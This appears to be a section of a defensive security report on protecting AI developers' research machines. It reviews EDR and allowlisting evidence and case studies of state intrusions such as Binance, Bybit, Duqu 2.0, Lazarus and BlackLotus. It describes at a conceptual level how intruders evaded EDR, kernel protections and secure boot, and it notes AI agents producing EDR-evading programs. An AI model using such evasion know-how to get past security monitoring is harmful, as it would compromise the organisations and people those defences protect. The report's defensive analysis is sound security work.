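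Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced only a handful of detections in each scenario because they grouped related alerts, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds. In one protection test every action was harmless, but three of the 11 products still blocked something. MITRE dropped another test, which involved changes to a company's login system, because it was too hard to distinguish the attack from legitimate administration. The evaluation also included machines without a sensor, and many products missed activity on them. A workstation that a research group has built for itself can go unmonitored in the same way.

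Participation in MITRE's evaluations fell from 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, some of the largest vendors, withdrew in 2025, saying they wanted to concentrate on their products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) gives other possible reasons. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, conceded that the test may have become too hard, and a CrowdStrike director called the tests "vendor theater". Clancy also warned against comparing years, because each round imitates different attackers. This makes it hard to tell how much EDR has improved. Shen and colleagues found that the average alarm rate for recorded steps rose from 69.8% in the 2020 round to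 85.5% in the 2022 round, but part of the rise may be due to differences in the attacks.

AI agents can now produce programs that get past many EDR products. *BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 71 of 90 runs, lightweight AI agents produced a program that the tested products did not stop. Such tests count a product as failing even if it silently raised an alert that an analyst could have acted on. They also use unfamiliar Windows programs, which an enforced allowlist should refuse if it also checks libraries. Allowlisting and EDR therefore work better together than these results for EDR alone suggest, at least on machines where researchers can tolerate a strict allowlist.

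Other recent figures are harder to interpret. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 products passed its test, but a pass mark doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. Picus Security's *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026) draws on more than 338 million simulated attacks, and Picus sells such simulations. The 37% figure also covers companies' defences in general, so it is weak evidence about EDR alone.

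Better evidence may come in January 2027, when the British company SE Labs expects to publish results from a new test called PIVOT. Its testers imitate whole attacks by state groups and criminals, and record whether each product interrupts the attack before serious harm or notices it but lets the attacker continue. Poireault reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos are among the participants. MITRE (2025) has also planned a round of testing for 2026.

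### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Dwell time is the number of days between an intruder's arrival and the victim's discovery of the intrusion. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, spent investigating real intrusions in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days.

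These figures describe only the intrusions that somebody found and Mandiant investigated. The median for espionage could be longer if it included intruders nobody has noticed yet. The figures may also underrepresent companies that remove an intruder within an hour, since those companies have less need to hire outside investigators.

The figures also don't measure how long an implant lasts on a laptop with EDR, because many long intrusions took place on VPN servers, routers and similar network-edge devices, which usually can't run EDR software. Mandiant links the rise in the overall median to intruders who stay on such devices. One kind of malware used there remained for nearly 400 days. An intruder on a router can capture passwords as they cross the network, without touching a workstation. An AI developer could therefore lose researchers' credentials even with excellent sensors on every research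 machine.

The median was also 122 days for North Korean IT workers, people who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. They log in with accounts their employers gave them and often do the work they were hired for, so EDR has little to flag.

Victims found the first sign of an intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. In the other 48%, the first sign came from outsiders such as the police, another company or the attackers. Kutscher doesn't say how many of the internal discoveries came from EDR, so 52% isn't an EDR detection rate.

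Many organisations delete logs after 90 days. The espionage intrusions in Mandiant's figures had a median dwell time of 122 days, so at least half would have begun before the oldest surviving record. Investigators might then find the implant but not how it arrived or which credentials the intruder took first. Kutscher recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days. Event records from hundreds of research machines take up a lot of storage, so a company might keep program starts, logins and network connections for a year or more and delete the bulkier file events sooner.

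At the other extreme, some criminals act before an analyst can read an alert. One group often gains access and passes it to another that does the serious damage. The median time between gaining access and passing it on fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original infection. An alert about minor malware on a researcher's laptop therefore needs immediate attention. A team that can't respond at night can set the product to isolate the machine automatically for a few reliable types of alert, though this will sometimes interrupt harmless work.

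### The CrowdStrike outage and the move out of the kernel

EDR can also cause a major incident. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows machines that ran its Falcon sensor. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

The update was a small file of detection instructions, not a new version of the sensor. CrowdStrike later explained that the sensor supplied 20 input values while the new instructions called for a 21st. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read memory it shouldn't have used. An ordinary program that makes this mistake usually closes, but this part of the sensor ran inside the kernel, so Windows stopped the whole machine. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, because the sensor loaded the same file early during start-up.

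CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that had crashed often couldn't stay on long enough to receive the correction. Technicians had to start many of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If BitLocker encrypted the drive, they might also need the recovery key, which some organisations had stored on servers that had crashed too. Macs and Linux machines didn't receive the faulty file.

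Customers could already delay new versions of the sensor, but that setting didn't apply to detection instructions, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over them. As with new packages, delay carries a security risk, because machines lack protection against the newest attacks while they wait. A few hours on a small test group would have caught this fault. For an AI developer, that group should include some research machines, since their unusual drivers and kernels may make them react differently from office laptops.

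The outage strengthened the case for moving security software out of the Windows kernel. In June 2025 Microsoft said it would give security vendors a private preview of a new platform in July. The platform lets their products run as ordinary programs while Windows supplies the events they need. Apple began a similar change on Macs in 2019, when it introduced the Endpoint Security interface and started phasing out other companies' kernel software.

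A faulty sensor is much less likely to crash the machine if it runs outside the kernel. Windows can restart it while the researcher keeps working. Having fewer drivers in the kernel also leaves fewer flaws there for intruders to exploit. But vendors then depend on Microsoft to supply the right events quickly enough, and they can't add a new source of information until Microsoft supports it. The operating system also has to protect the sensor from an intruder with administrator rights, who might otherwise close it. An intruder who controls the kernel can withhold events whether the sensor runs inside or outside the kernel.

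## What happened when state operators went after developers' computers?

Product tests run EDR against a scripted attack that lasts a few days, while state operators can spend months on one company. Public reports on several of their intrusions now show which controls the victims had and what those controls did.

### Binance, from June to October 2026

Intruders robbed Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, mainly through its engineers' computers. Binance (2026) puts the loss at about $6.34 billion and traces the attack to June.

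That month, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallet systems searched the web for a popular AI coding tool and ended up installing a tampered copy of Homebrew, a package manager that many developers use on Macs. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) cites a person familiar with the incident as saying that the attackers had advertised the malicious version so that it appeared above the real one in the search results. Binance's security team noticed an anomaly, replaced the engineer's computer and changed all the related credentials.

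This seems to have removed the intruders from that machine. But they had already learned what the engineer did and who his colleagues on the wallet team were, and they could use that information after losing access. Binance doesn't say how long the tampered software ran before the team noticed it.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how the attackers patiently approached a second engineer in September. His profile on a job site mentioned his work at Binance, and a supposed project director contacted him through the site. A supposed HR representative then interviewed him on video and shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos. Someone claiming to be the chief executive held the second interview. Near the end, the engineer was told to download an assignment onto his work computer, and the assignment ran malicious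 code during setup.

*Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Binance's admission that its endpoint security tools did not detect this code. Binance calls it "zero-day malware", which probably means that the malware was new to the security tools, since the accounts of this interview describe no undisclosed software flaw and the engineer ran the code himself.

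The malware replaced pyenv, a tool for managing copies of Python, with a malicious version that started a command shell and connected to the attackers' server. This was a good way to hide, because developers' tools routinely start shells.

On October 20 the intruders used the second engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two other engineers' computers. One belonged to the engineer whose computer they had infected in June, the other to a software engineer on the wallet team. The published accounts don't explain how the intruders used the AI tool to do this. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests the tool had more access than it needed. An internal AI tool that can act on many people's computers needs the same protection as a management console.

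On the first engineer's new computer, the intruders found a token that let them deploy containers. Binance had changed his credentials only four months earlier, but his job still required this kind of access, so his computer again held a valid token. Changing credentials makes stolen copies useless but doesn't reduce what the next intruder will find.

The theft took place on October 29. According to the passage of Binance's report that Muncaster quotes, between 17:15 and 19:56 the attackers logged on to the wallet software engineer's computer, used the credentials stolen from the first engineer to deploy a container, and ran a script. At 20:05 UTC, they began moving money through an internal service that signs transactions. Within four minutes, five of Binance's internet-connected wallets had sent out 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. An internal alert about large transfers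 came only after the first wallets had sent money.

The theft continued after Binance suspended withdrawals. The attackers had used an Ethereum feature to give their own program partial control over one wallet, and that permission worked independently of Binance's withdrawal system. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56, and Binance cancelled the permission 14 minutes later. With its partners' help, it froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

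The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor for the Binance theft (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The FBI holds the same group responsible for the Bybit theft. Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, called the accusation "a trite provocation" (Kim and Kim, 2026, *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*). The attribution is credible because the methods match the group's earlier work. But the FBI's public alert is mostly about where the money went, so outsiders can't check how the bureau identified the thieves.

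### Was there an allowlist at Binance?

Binance has said that the second engineer's computer had endpoint security tools, but not whether it had an allowlist. The case therefore isn't evidence that an allowlist failed, or that the lack of one let the attackers in.

An allowlist probably would not have stopped the interview assignment, because setup code of this kind usually runs through an approved interpreter or developer tool. Strict rules based on hashes or signatures should have blocked the fake pyenv if it was a compiled program, but it would have run if it was a script or if administrators had approved everything in Homebrew's folder. Even if the allowlist had blocked it, the assignment might already have copied the engineer's credentials.

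The June infection was more preventable. An engineer who can get Homebrew and AI coding tools from the company's software catalogue has no reason to search for them, and the management console can block installers from other sources. Muncaster quotes Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, who argues for stronger controls on what employees can download and run on corporate laptops but concedes that developer laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without harming the work.

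Binance has since tightened its device controls but hasn't disclosed the settings. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that Yi He, the co-chief executive, said the company had loosened some permissions while pushing to adopt AI this year. The article doesn't link those permissions to the theft. Binance is also setting up sandboxes, isolated environments for company devices that can raise an alert when they detect danger.

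Early accounts of an intrusion deserve some caution. In its *Security Incident Update*, posted within hours of the last transfer, Binance said it suspected that one engineer's laptop had been compromised. Four days later it described intrusions on three engineers' computers. Greig reports that Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers had destroyed their tools and traces as they went. This is a strong argument for EDR that sends its records to a central service immediately, because wiping a laptop doesn't delete copies held elsewhere. Such records are useful even when the product raises no alarm.

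### Fake interviews elsewhere

StepSecurity's *The Take-Home Test That Runs on Your Work Laptop* cites a September 2026 advisory from the FBI and agencies in the United States, Japan, Australia and Germany, which reported that North Korean actors had used fake job interviews to infect at least 30,000 devices in more than 100 countries. Many of these were presumably job seekers' own computers, so the figure doesn't show how often the method works against managed laptops.

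The security company JFrog described one of the more elaborate operations, a fake company called AccuraSoftHire. AccuraSoftHire had a careers site, advertisements on well-known job boards, and recruiters whose LinkedIn profiles had an identity-verification mark. Applicants received a take-home test that loaded malware. JFrog found no link to the Binance theft.

StepSecurity, which sells protection for developers' machines, examined the packages behind the test. Two of them had been available on npm for about five and seven months before the registry replaced them in November. A rule that holds back new packages for a week would have let both through for most of that time. The two had more than 4,000 downloads in 2026, though some of these were probably by automated scanners and copies of the registry.

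Blocking known malicious servers would not have helped for long either. The malware looked up its current server address in the public transactions of an Ethereum wallet, so the attackers could move to a new server without changing the malware on victims' machines. StepSecurity decoded all 609 transactions the wallet had sent since July and found eight different servers.

AI researchers are attractive targets for this approach. Companies recruit them heavily, and coding tests are a normal part of applying for a job, so a request to run a stranger's code doesn't seem odd. A researcher who wonders whether a test is safe also can't easily ask their employer's security team without revealing a plan to leave.

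StepSecurity advises employers to ask their developers whether anyone has run an interview assignment, or a "driver" supplied by a recruiter, on a company laptop. If anyone has, the employer should treat every credential on that machine as stolen. People will answer honestly only if they trust the company not to punish them. A company could also give staff a disposable virtual machine with no credentials or shared folders, and let them use it for any outside code without explaining why. Telling people to use a personal computer instead is less reliable, because that computer may be logged in to the company's chat or code repository.

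### Safe{Wallet} and Bybit, February 2025

The same North Korean group had robbed Bybit 20 months earlier through a Mac belonging to a developer at Safe. Bybit managed its reserves with Safe's product Safe{Wallet}, and several Bybit staff had to approve each transfer on Safe's website.

According to preliminary findings that Safe and Mandiant published in March 2025, the developer's Mac ran a Docker project (a set of files for building and starting a container) on February 4. The project was disguised as a stock investment simulator, and it contacted a server that the attackers controlled. It was gone by the time investigators examined the Mac, but related files in the downloads folder suggested that someone had tricked the developer into downloading it.

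The next day, the intruders began using the developer's session tokens to enter Safe's Amazon Web Services account. The tokens let them skip the second login check. They tried to register their own device for that check but failed. Safe's settings required the developer to log in again every 12 hours, which forced the intruders to fit their work around the developer's schedule.

These limits slowed the attackers but left them enough time. On February 19 they altered the code of Safe's website to behave differently for Bybit. Two days later Bybit's staff approved what looked on their screens like a routine transfer, and the approval gave the attackers control of the wallet. About two minutes after the theft, the attackers restored the website's original code. They had also removed their malware from the Mac and cleared its command history.

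The attack took 17 days from the first infection. In its account, Safe doesn't mention any alert from the developer's Mac or say whether an allowlist was in force. An allowlist or EDR on the Mac would have had little visibility into what ran inside the container, though EDR might have detected the connection to a new server.

Safe had better opportunities to detect or stop the attack in its cloud account. The intruders connected through a commercial VPN, which hides a user's real location, and their software identified itself as Kali Linux, a Linux version made for security testing. Both should have been unusual for this developer. A rule that accepted the session only from the developer's managed laptop would have forced the attackers to work through the Mac, where EDR might have detected them. The attackers were also able to change the website without going through Safe's normal release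 process. At an AI company, the comparable weakness is a research account that can change the code of a training run without a second person's review.

### MITRE's research network, 2024

An intruder may also bypass the research machines. MITRE disclosed in April 2024 that a foreign state operator had broken into NERVE, a network that gives MITRE researchers storage, computing and tools for joint projects. MITRE linked the intrusion to a group that Mandiant calls UNC5221 and suspects of working for China.

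The attack began on December 31, 2023. The intruders came in through a VPN appliance, which lets staff connect to the network from outside, by using two flaws that were then undisclosed. They took over existing sessions to get past the second login check, then used a stolen administrator account to reach the servers that ran the network's virtual machines.

The intruders created their own virtual machines on these servers, and these machines did not appear in the normal management inventory. MITRE didn't know they existed, so it couldn't have installed sensors on them. The VPN appliance was also a type that normally can't run EDR software. The intruders could therefore work from two places that endpoint controls didn't cover, and they copied data out in January.

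MITRE says it followed the manufacturer's and the government's advice on upgrading and hardening the appliance, but did not detect the intruders moving to the virtual machine servers. It found no sign that they had reached its main corporate network. Separating the research network seems to have limited the damage, although it did not protect the researchers whose work was on that network.

### A case that the sensor caught

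In July 2024, KnowBe4, an American security training company, published a rare account of a successful defence. It had hired a software engineer for an internal AI team after four video interviews and a background check. The new employee was a North Korean IT worker using a stolen American identity and an AI-altered photograph.

KnowBe4 sent the employee a Mac. Soon after it arrived, somebody began loading malware onto it, and the EDR software raised an alert at 9:55 p.m. Analysts contacted the employee, who blamed an attempt to fix a router. When the employee stopped responding, the analysts isolated the Mac, about 25 minutes after the first alert. KnowBe4 says it lost no data.

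Besides the sensor, it helped that the analysts were on duty in the evening and were willing to question a new colleague's explanation. New employees had access to little more than email, chat and training, so 25 minutes wasn't long enough to do serious harm. It also helped that the intruder carelessly loaded malware almost at once.

### Which controls worked?

The table separates what the victims and investigators have reported from what seems likely.

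| Case | Reported to have worked | Reported to have failed | Absent or not disclosed | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance, June 2026 | Detection; replacement of the computer and credentials | Nothing stopped the tampered installer from running | Allowlist and installation rules not disclosed | Limiting downloads to a company catalogue would probably have prevented the infection |
| Binance, September to October 2026 | An alert on large transfers, after the theft had begun | Endpoint security tools missed the malware | Allowlist not disclosed | An allowlist would probably have let the assignment run, but might have blocked the fake pyenv |
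| Safe{Wallet} and Bybit, 2025 | The attempt to register a new login device failed; sessions expired after 12 hours | Stolen session tokens got past the second login check | EDR and allowlist not disclosed | Accepting sessions only from managed laptops would have made the attack harder |
| MITRE, 2024 | Main corporate network apparently not reached | Hardening of the VPN appliance; detection of movement to other systems | The intruders' own virtual machines were missing from the inventory | The VPN appliance ran no EDR, and an allowlist on laptops would not have helped |
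| KnowBe4, 2024 | EDR alert; isolation in about 25 minutes; limited access for new staff | Interviews and background check | Allowlist not disclosed | A strict allowlist might have blocked the malware before the alert |

EDR or similar monitoring has both the clearest successes and the clearest failure. It succeeded at Binance in June and at KnowBe4, and in both cases analysts acted on an early infection. It failed at Binance in September. No victim has reported an allowlist stopping these intruders or failing to stop them, so these cases provide no direct evidence about allowlisting. Disk encryption made no difference in any of them because nobody stole a switched-off computer.

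Attackers used session tokens and other credentials to turn the intrusions into major incidents. At Binance and Safe, they needed no further mistake after the first engineer ran the hostile code. The damage depended on what that engineer's computer could reach and how long the stolen access remained valid. A research team that can't stop its researchers from running unfamiliar code can still limit the damage with little effort, by keeping tokens for the training cluster short-lived and requiring a fresh approval before anyone exports model weights.

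### The attacks that nobody publishes

Five episodes are a poor basis for estimating how often a control works, because organizations seldom disclose attacks they stop. If an EDR product ended 95 of 100 intrusions within the first hour and the other five became public disasters, anyone who studied only the public cases would conclude that the product fails every time.

Public reports of prevented attacks are rare, but Binance says its security team detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats during 2026. These included fake interviews, malicious software disguised as developer tools, compromised packages and browser extensions, and fake video-call applications. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told reporters that Binance was "just getting barraged", according to AsiaOne.

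If those 57 cases were comparable with the one that succeeded, Binance's defences stopped 57 of 58 attempts, or 98%. That would be an impressive rate for any security control, but it isn't enough against an opponent who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1 in 58 chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 58 succeeds is

1 − (57/58)^58 ≈ 64%

Halving each attempt's chance of success lowers the chance that at least one succeeds to about 40%. Real attempts aren't independent. The intruders at Binance, for example, used what they learned in June to choose a target in October. A company targeted this often therefore has to plan for an attempt to succeed, and limit what one engineer's computer can reach.

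Binance published the figure of 57 while explaining a record loss, and had every reason to show that its security team was otherwise effective. It didn't define a case, so an email that a filter rejected might count the same as malware that ran for a day. The published accounts don't make clear whether the June infection is one of the 57, or which control stopped each attempt. If most attempts ended because an engineer grew suspicious of a recruiter, the figure is weak evidence about EDR and no evidence about allowlists.

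KnowBe4's account has a similar bias. The company sells training against deception, so it benefits from a story about deception, especially one in which it lost nothing. Companies without such a product have less reason to admit that they hired a North Korean operator.

The public record also overrepresents thefts of money. Greig cites an estimate by Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, that North Korea was behind almost 90% of losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026. Such thefts are hard to hide because the transfers are public and customers want their money back. The attackers spent weeks on Binance engineers' computers without setting off any alarm that the company has reported, but Binance learned of the intrusion within minutes of the first transfers.

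An AI developer would have no comparable signal. Someone who copies a training method or a repository leaves the original in place, and a state that benefits from the theft has no reason to announce it. The public record would look much the same whether such intrusions were common or rare. If companies reported the stage at which they stopped each attempt and the control that stopped it, even when the attempt did no damage, defenders could much better judge which controls to put on research machines first.

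## Can these controls stop an implant that arrives through a software flaw or hides below the operating system?

The attackers at Binance and Safe needed an engineer to run their code, but an attacker who exploits a flaw in a running program may not need anyone's help. The implant can then hide in memory, in the kernel, or in the software that starts before the operating system.

### Where the checks stop

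If a researcher opens a web page that exploits a flaw in an approved browser, the attacker's code runs inside the browser. The allowlist check happened when the browser started, and no new program starts to trigger another. App Control also checks libraries that a program loads from files, but not code that goes straight from the network into memory.

This gap matters most at the start of an attack. Modern browsers run web pages in a sandbox that can't read the researcher's files, so the attacker usually needs another flaw to reach an SSH key. The attacker's code also stops running when the browser closes. To stay longer, most attackers put a file on the disk, which a strict allowlist may block.

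EDR depends on the kernel, so an intruder who can change the kernel's memory can cut off the sensor's information or disable the sensor. No setting in the EDR product can fully prevent this. But the sensor can record the steps the intruder takes to reach the kernel, and disabling it doesn't delete the records it has already sent. If somebody has set an alert for it, a sudden drop in events from a laptop that is still online can also be a warning sign. An intruder in the laptop's kernel can't directly change the logs of the login service or the training cluster.

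### Memory only: Duqu 2.0

In early 2015 the security company Kaspersky discovered intruders in its own network. It named their malware Duqu 2.0, after an earlier espionage tool, and believed that a state had sponsored the attack. According to Kaspersky's *Duqu is back* (2015), the intruders mainly wanted information about the company's newest technologies and took no interest in departments such as sales and legal. Intruders at an AI developer would probably choose similar targets.

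The Duqu 2.0 attack began with an employee in a small Asia-Pacific office. Investigators couldn't establish how the intruders got in, because somebody had wiped the mailbox and browsing history on one of the first infected machines. In *The Duqu 2.0 Technical Details* (2015), Kaspersky suspects a targeted email and infers that it used an undisclosed flaw, because the machines were fully patched. Kaspersky believes the intruders used up to three such flaws.

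The Duqu 2.0 implant ran only in memory. A flaw in the Windows kernel let the intruders tamper with Kaspersky's own security product as it ran, so the product treated the implant as trusted and stopped monitoring it. Restarting a computer removed the implant, but other infected computers could put it back. Splunk's *Duqu 2.0* points out that shutting down every system at once would have cleaned the network, but a single missed machine could have reinfected the rest.

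The intruders still left traces elsewhere. They spread by sending installer files to other computers, which produced log entries, and they put malicious drivers on network gateways to carry their traffic. An allowlist that covered installers might have slowed the spread, but the intruders had administrator rights over the whole Windows network, so they could have tried to change the allowlist's rules first.

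Kaspersky found the intrusion while testing a prototype of a new detection product on its own network. Some of the implant's modules date from July and August 2014, so the intruders may have been on the network for months. Without the prototype, which few companies would have, the intrusion could have lasted much longer.

### In the kernel: Lazarus and its drivers

Windows makes it hard to run unsigned code in the kernel, so attackers look for flaws in code that is already signed. Vojtěšek, in *Lazarus and the FudModule Rootkit*, distinguishes three ways an intruder with administrator rights can exploit such flaws.

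| Way into the kernel | Difficulty for the attacker | What defenders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bring a signed driver with a published flaw | Low, because exploit code is often public | Block the driver by its hash, or notice its arrival |
| Bring a signed driver with an undisclosed flaw | Moderate; one scan of drivers found 34 flaws | Allow only approved drivers, or investigate an unusual one |
| Exploit an undisclosed flaw in one of Windows' own drivers | High | Install the patch once Microsoft has one |

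Lazarus, a North Korean state operator, first used the easiest method, which was to bring signed drivers with known flaws and use them to install a rootkit, a program that hides an intrusion by tampering with the operating system. Later it exploited a flaw in AppLocker's central driver, which is part of Windows. Machines were vulnerable even if their owners had never turned AppLocker on.

The rootkit tried to suspend the protected processes of three security products, including Microsoft Defender and CrowdStrike Falcon. The security company Avast, where Vojtěšek worked, found the flaw in a real attack and reported it to Microsoft in August 2023. Microsoft fixed it in February 2024, so Lazarus had about six more months to use it.

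The fix forced Lazarus to find another flaw, which it did quickly. Gen Digital's *Evolution of Lazarus FudModule* describes a malware sample, found by researchers in early June 2024, that exploited a different built-in driver, which handles network connections. The targets included people in aerospace and cryptocurrency engineering.

Lazarus exploited the same networking driver again in 2026, this time through a new kernel flaw. The security company Check Point traced a campaign in which fake recruiters sent a job description to people in the defence and aerospace industries. According to SC Media's *DPRK’s Lazarus Group exploits Windows zero-day in backdoor campaign*, the flaw let the latest rootkit disable logging, suppress security software and disrupt Smart App Control, a Windows feature that blocks unfamiliar programs.

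Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that a blocklist couldn't help, because every Windows machine needs this driver to use its network connection. Microsoft fixed the flaw on August 11. SecurityWeek's *Fresh Windows Zero-Day Exploited in North Korean Cyberattacks* dates the start of the campaign to early 2026, but it isn't clear when Lazarus began using the flaw.

Defenders still had several chances to catch the attack before it reached the kernel. The victim had to open an archive and start a genuine, signed PDF viewer, which then loaded a malicious library. An allowlist that checks only programs would have approved the viewer, but one that also checks libraries could have blocked the malicious one. The malware then contacted a server through Microsoft OneDrive, examined the machine and set itself up to survive a restart. All of this happened before the kernel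 exploit, so a working sensor could have recorded it and sent the records off the machine.

### Below the operating system: BlackLotus

A bootkit is malware that runs before Windows, so it can weaken the system's defences as they load. In 2023 the security company ESET published the first analysis of BlackLotus, a bootkit that could bypass secure boot on fully updated Windows 11 machines. Criminals had been selling it on hacking forums for $5,000 since at least October 2022, according to *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023) on ESET's research site, WeLiveSecurity. That price is within the budget RAND gives an OC2 attacker, a single professional, so an attack below the operating system doesn't always take a state's resources.

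BlackLotus exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. The fix didn't stop it because secure boot still trusted the older start-up files, as in the 2026 attack on BitLocker, and the malware included copies of them.

The bootkit turned off Microsoft Defender and a Windows feature that protects the kernel. It also suspended BitLocker disk encryption, because the altered start-up files would otherwise have made Windows ask for the recovery key, alerting the victim. If the management console reports within minutes that a research machine has lost its disk encryption or kernel protection, the security team can investigate before the researcher next logs in to the cluster.

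Late in 2022, ESET's products detected an ordinary part of the BlackLotus bootkit, a small program that downloaded further malware, and this led the company's researchers to six installers. They never learned how attackers delivered the bootkit to victims, and they found so few samples that they believed not many groups were using it.

BlackLotus stored its files on an accessible part of the disk. A firmware implant sits in a chip on the main board, so it can survive both replacing the disk and reinstalling Windows. In 2018 ESET found LoJax, the first such implant known from a real attack. An attacker must get past further hardware protections to write to that chip, while a bootkit like BlackLotus offers nearly the same power with less work. If an intruder may have controlled a machine at this level, replacing the whole computer is safer than reinstalling its operating system.

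### Why attackers often choose something easier

Rob Joyce ran Tailored Access Operations, the unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that broke into foreign networks. In a public talk in January 2016, he told security staff how to make his unit's work harder. Joyce said "it's not that common" for states to rely on undisclosed flaws, contrary to what many people believed, according to The Register's *NSA’s top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016). Patient attackers usually found an easier and less risky way into a large company, such as an unpatched flaw or an administrator's password left in a script.

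Joyce recommended allowlisting, tight permissions and fast patching. He considered allowlisting most important when intruders try to establish persistence. He also advised watching for users who behave abnormally, for example by opening data they have never used before. Good Morning America quoted him as saying, "Well-run networks really do make our job hard."

The talk is unusually direct evidence about how a state operator works, but an intelligence official has reasons to play down the agency's secret tools. Joyce was also describing ordinary corporate networks, which had many easy ways in. If an AI developer closes those, a determined state has more reason to use an undisclosed flaw.

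Counts of known attacks suggest that such flaws are still scarce. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Google's researchers could attribute the first use of 42 of the 2025 flaws. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* reports that they attributed 15 of these to commercial spyware companies and 12 to states. SANS quotes figures showing that less than a tenth of the 2025 flaws were in browsers and 48% were in business technology.

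RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, which makes 12 look very low. The comparison is rough, since one flaw can be used in many operations and nobody counts the flaws that remain secret. But it supports Joyce's claim that most state operations don't start with a new flaw.

Attackers who use a valuable flaw also risk losing it. Kaspersky's investigation led Microsoft to patch the kernel flaw, and Kaspersky added detection of the malware to its products. The intruders had changed the encryption and file names for each victim so that one discovery wouldn't expose the others. Those changes take time too. Costin Raiu, who led Kaspersky's research team, said the costs of the attack "must have been very high".

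The hidden part of an implant also has to receive commands and send out what it steals. Duqu 2.0 needed installers and gateways, Lazarus needed a malicious library and a OneDrive connection, and BlackLotus needed its downloader. Defenders have a better chance of finding these parts than of finding the code in the kernel. However, the record of known implants is biased, because an implant that left no such trace would probably not be in it.

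### Defences that raise the cost

Patching a flawed driver isn't enough by itself, because an intruder can bring the old version. Windows' driver blocklist can stop that version from loading, but it can't include a driver whose flaw nobody has reported, or one that Windows needs. Patching does work for Windows' own drivers, because it replaces the only copy that the intruder could use. An organisation needs both patching and the blocklist, and can go further by allowing only the drivers on an approved list.

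Hypervisor-protected code integrity (HVCI), a virtualisation-based protection in Windows, checks kernel code from outside the kernel. A hypervisor, the software layer that runs virtual machines, sits beneath Windows and allows only signed code to run in the kernel, even if an attacker has already made the kernel accept unsigned code.

Vojtěšek credits HVCI and similar measures with making custom kernel code much harder to run. Most attackers have had to turn to data-only attacks, which change values in the kernel's memory without adding code. The Lazarus rootkit worked this way and could still interfere with security software. BlackLotus used administrator rights to turn HVCI off and restarted the computer. HVCI therefore needs protection from anyone with administrator rights.

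Microsoft does not treat the separation between administrator and kernel as a security boundary, according to the policy Vojtěšek quotes, so it doesn't guarantee to fix every flaw that lets an administrator gain kernel access. This is one more reason to keep researchers out of administrator accounts for everyday work.

Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, targets flaws in how programs use memory. The processor attaches a small tag to each block of memory, and a program must present the matching tag to use that block. The tag changes when the program releases the block. If a use-after-free flaw makes the program use the released block again, the tags usually don't match and the system stops the program. The 2026 Lazarus flaw in Windows was a use-after-free flaw.

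A tag has four bits, so it has only 16 possible values. An attacker who guessed at random would succeed about once in 16 tries, and a wrong guess would normally crash the program and leave a record. Apple says its own attack specialists tried to rebuild recent exploit chains to get past the new protection and none worked, but Apple was testing its own product. The protection also depends on the chip, so a security team has to check which of its phones and Macs have it. It does nothing about flaws in a program's logic or a researcher who runs a fake coding test.

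Lockdown Mode is an optional setting on iPhones, iPads and Macs, unrelated to Santa's mode of the same name. It removes features that attackers have often exploited. For example, it blocks most kinds of message attachment and turns off some complex web technologies, so attackers can reach less code through a message or web page. Apple designed it for the few people whom spyware companies and states target individually, who could include senior researchers at an AI developer.

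Outside evidence for Lockdown Mode is better. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, reported in 2023 that the mode had warned some targets during an attack with spyware from NSO Group. Citizen Lab later said the mode would have blocked another NSO attack, and Apple's engineers agreed. These cases involved iPhones, so they are weaker evidence about Macs. A device can't enrol in management while the mode is on, so an organisation needs to enrol it before turning the mode on.

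Another Apple protection shows why such evidence can become outdated. An iPhone restarts itself if nobody unlocks it for 72 hours, which puts its data in a more secure state. In October 2026, Schneier on Security (2026) relayed a report by 404 Media that Magnet Forensics, which sells phone-unlocking tools to police, had found a way around the restart.

### AI-found flaws and the race to patch

Joyce has become much more worried since 2016. He went on to direct cybersecurity at the NSA, and after leaving the agency he began to warn that AI would find software flaws faster than organisations could fix them. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he told a conference in September 2025 that technology companies might fix their own products quickly, but that in general "we suck at patching".

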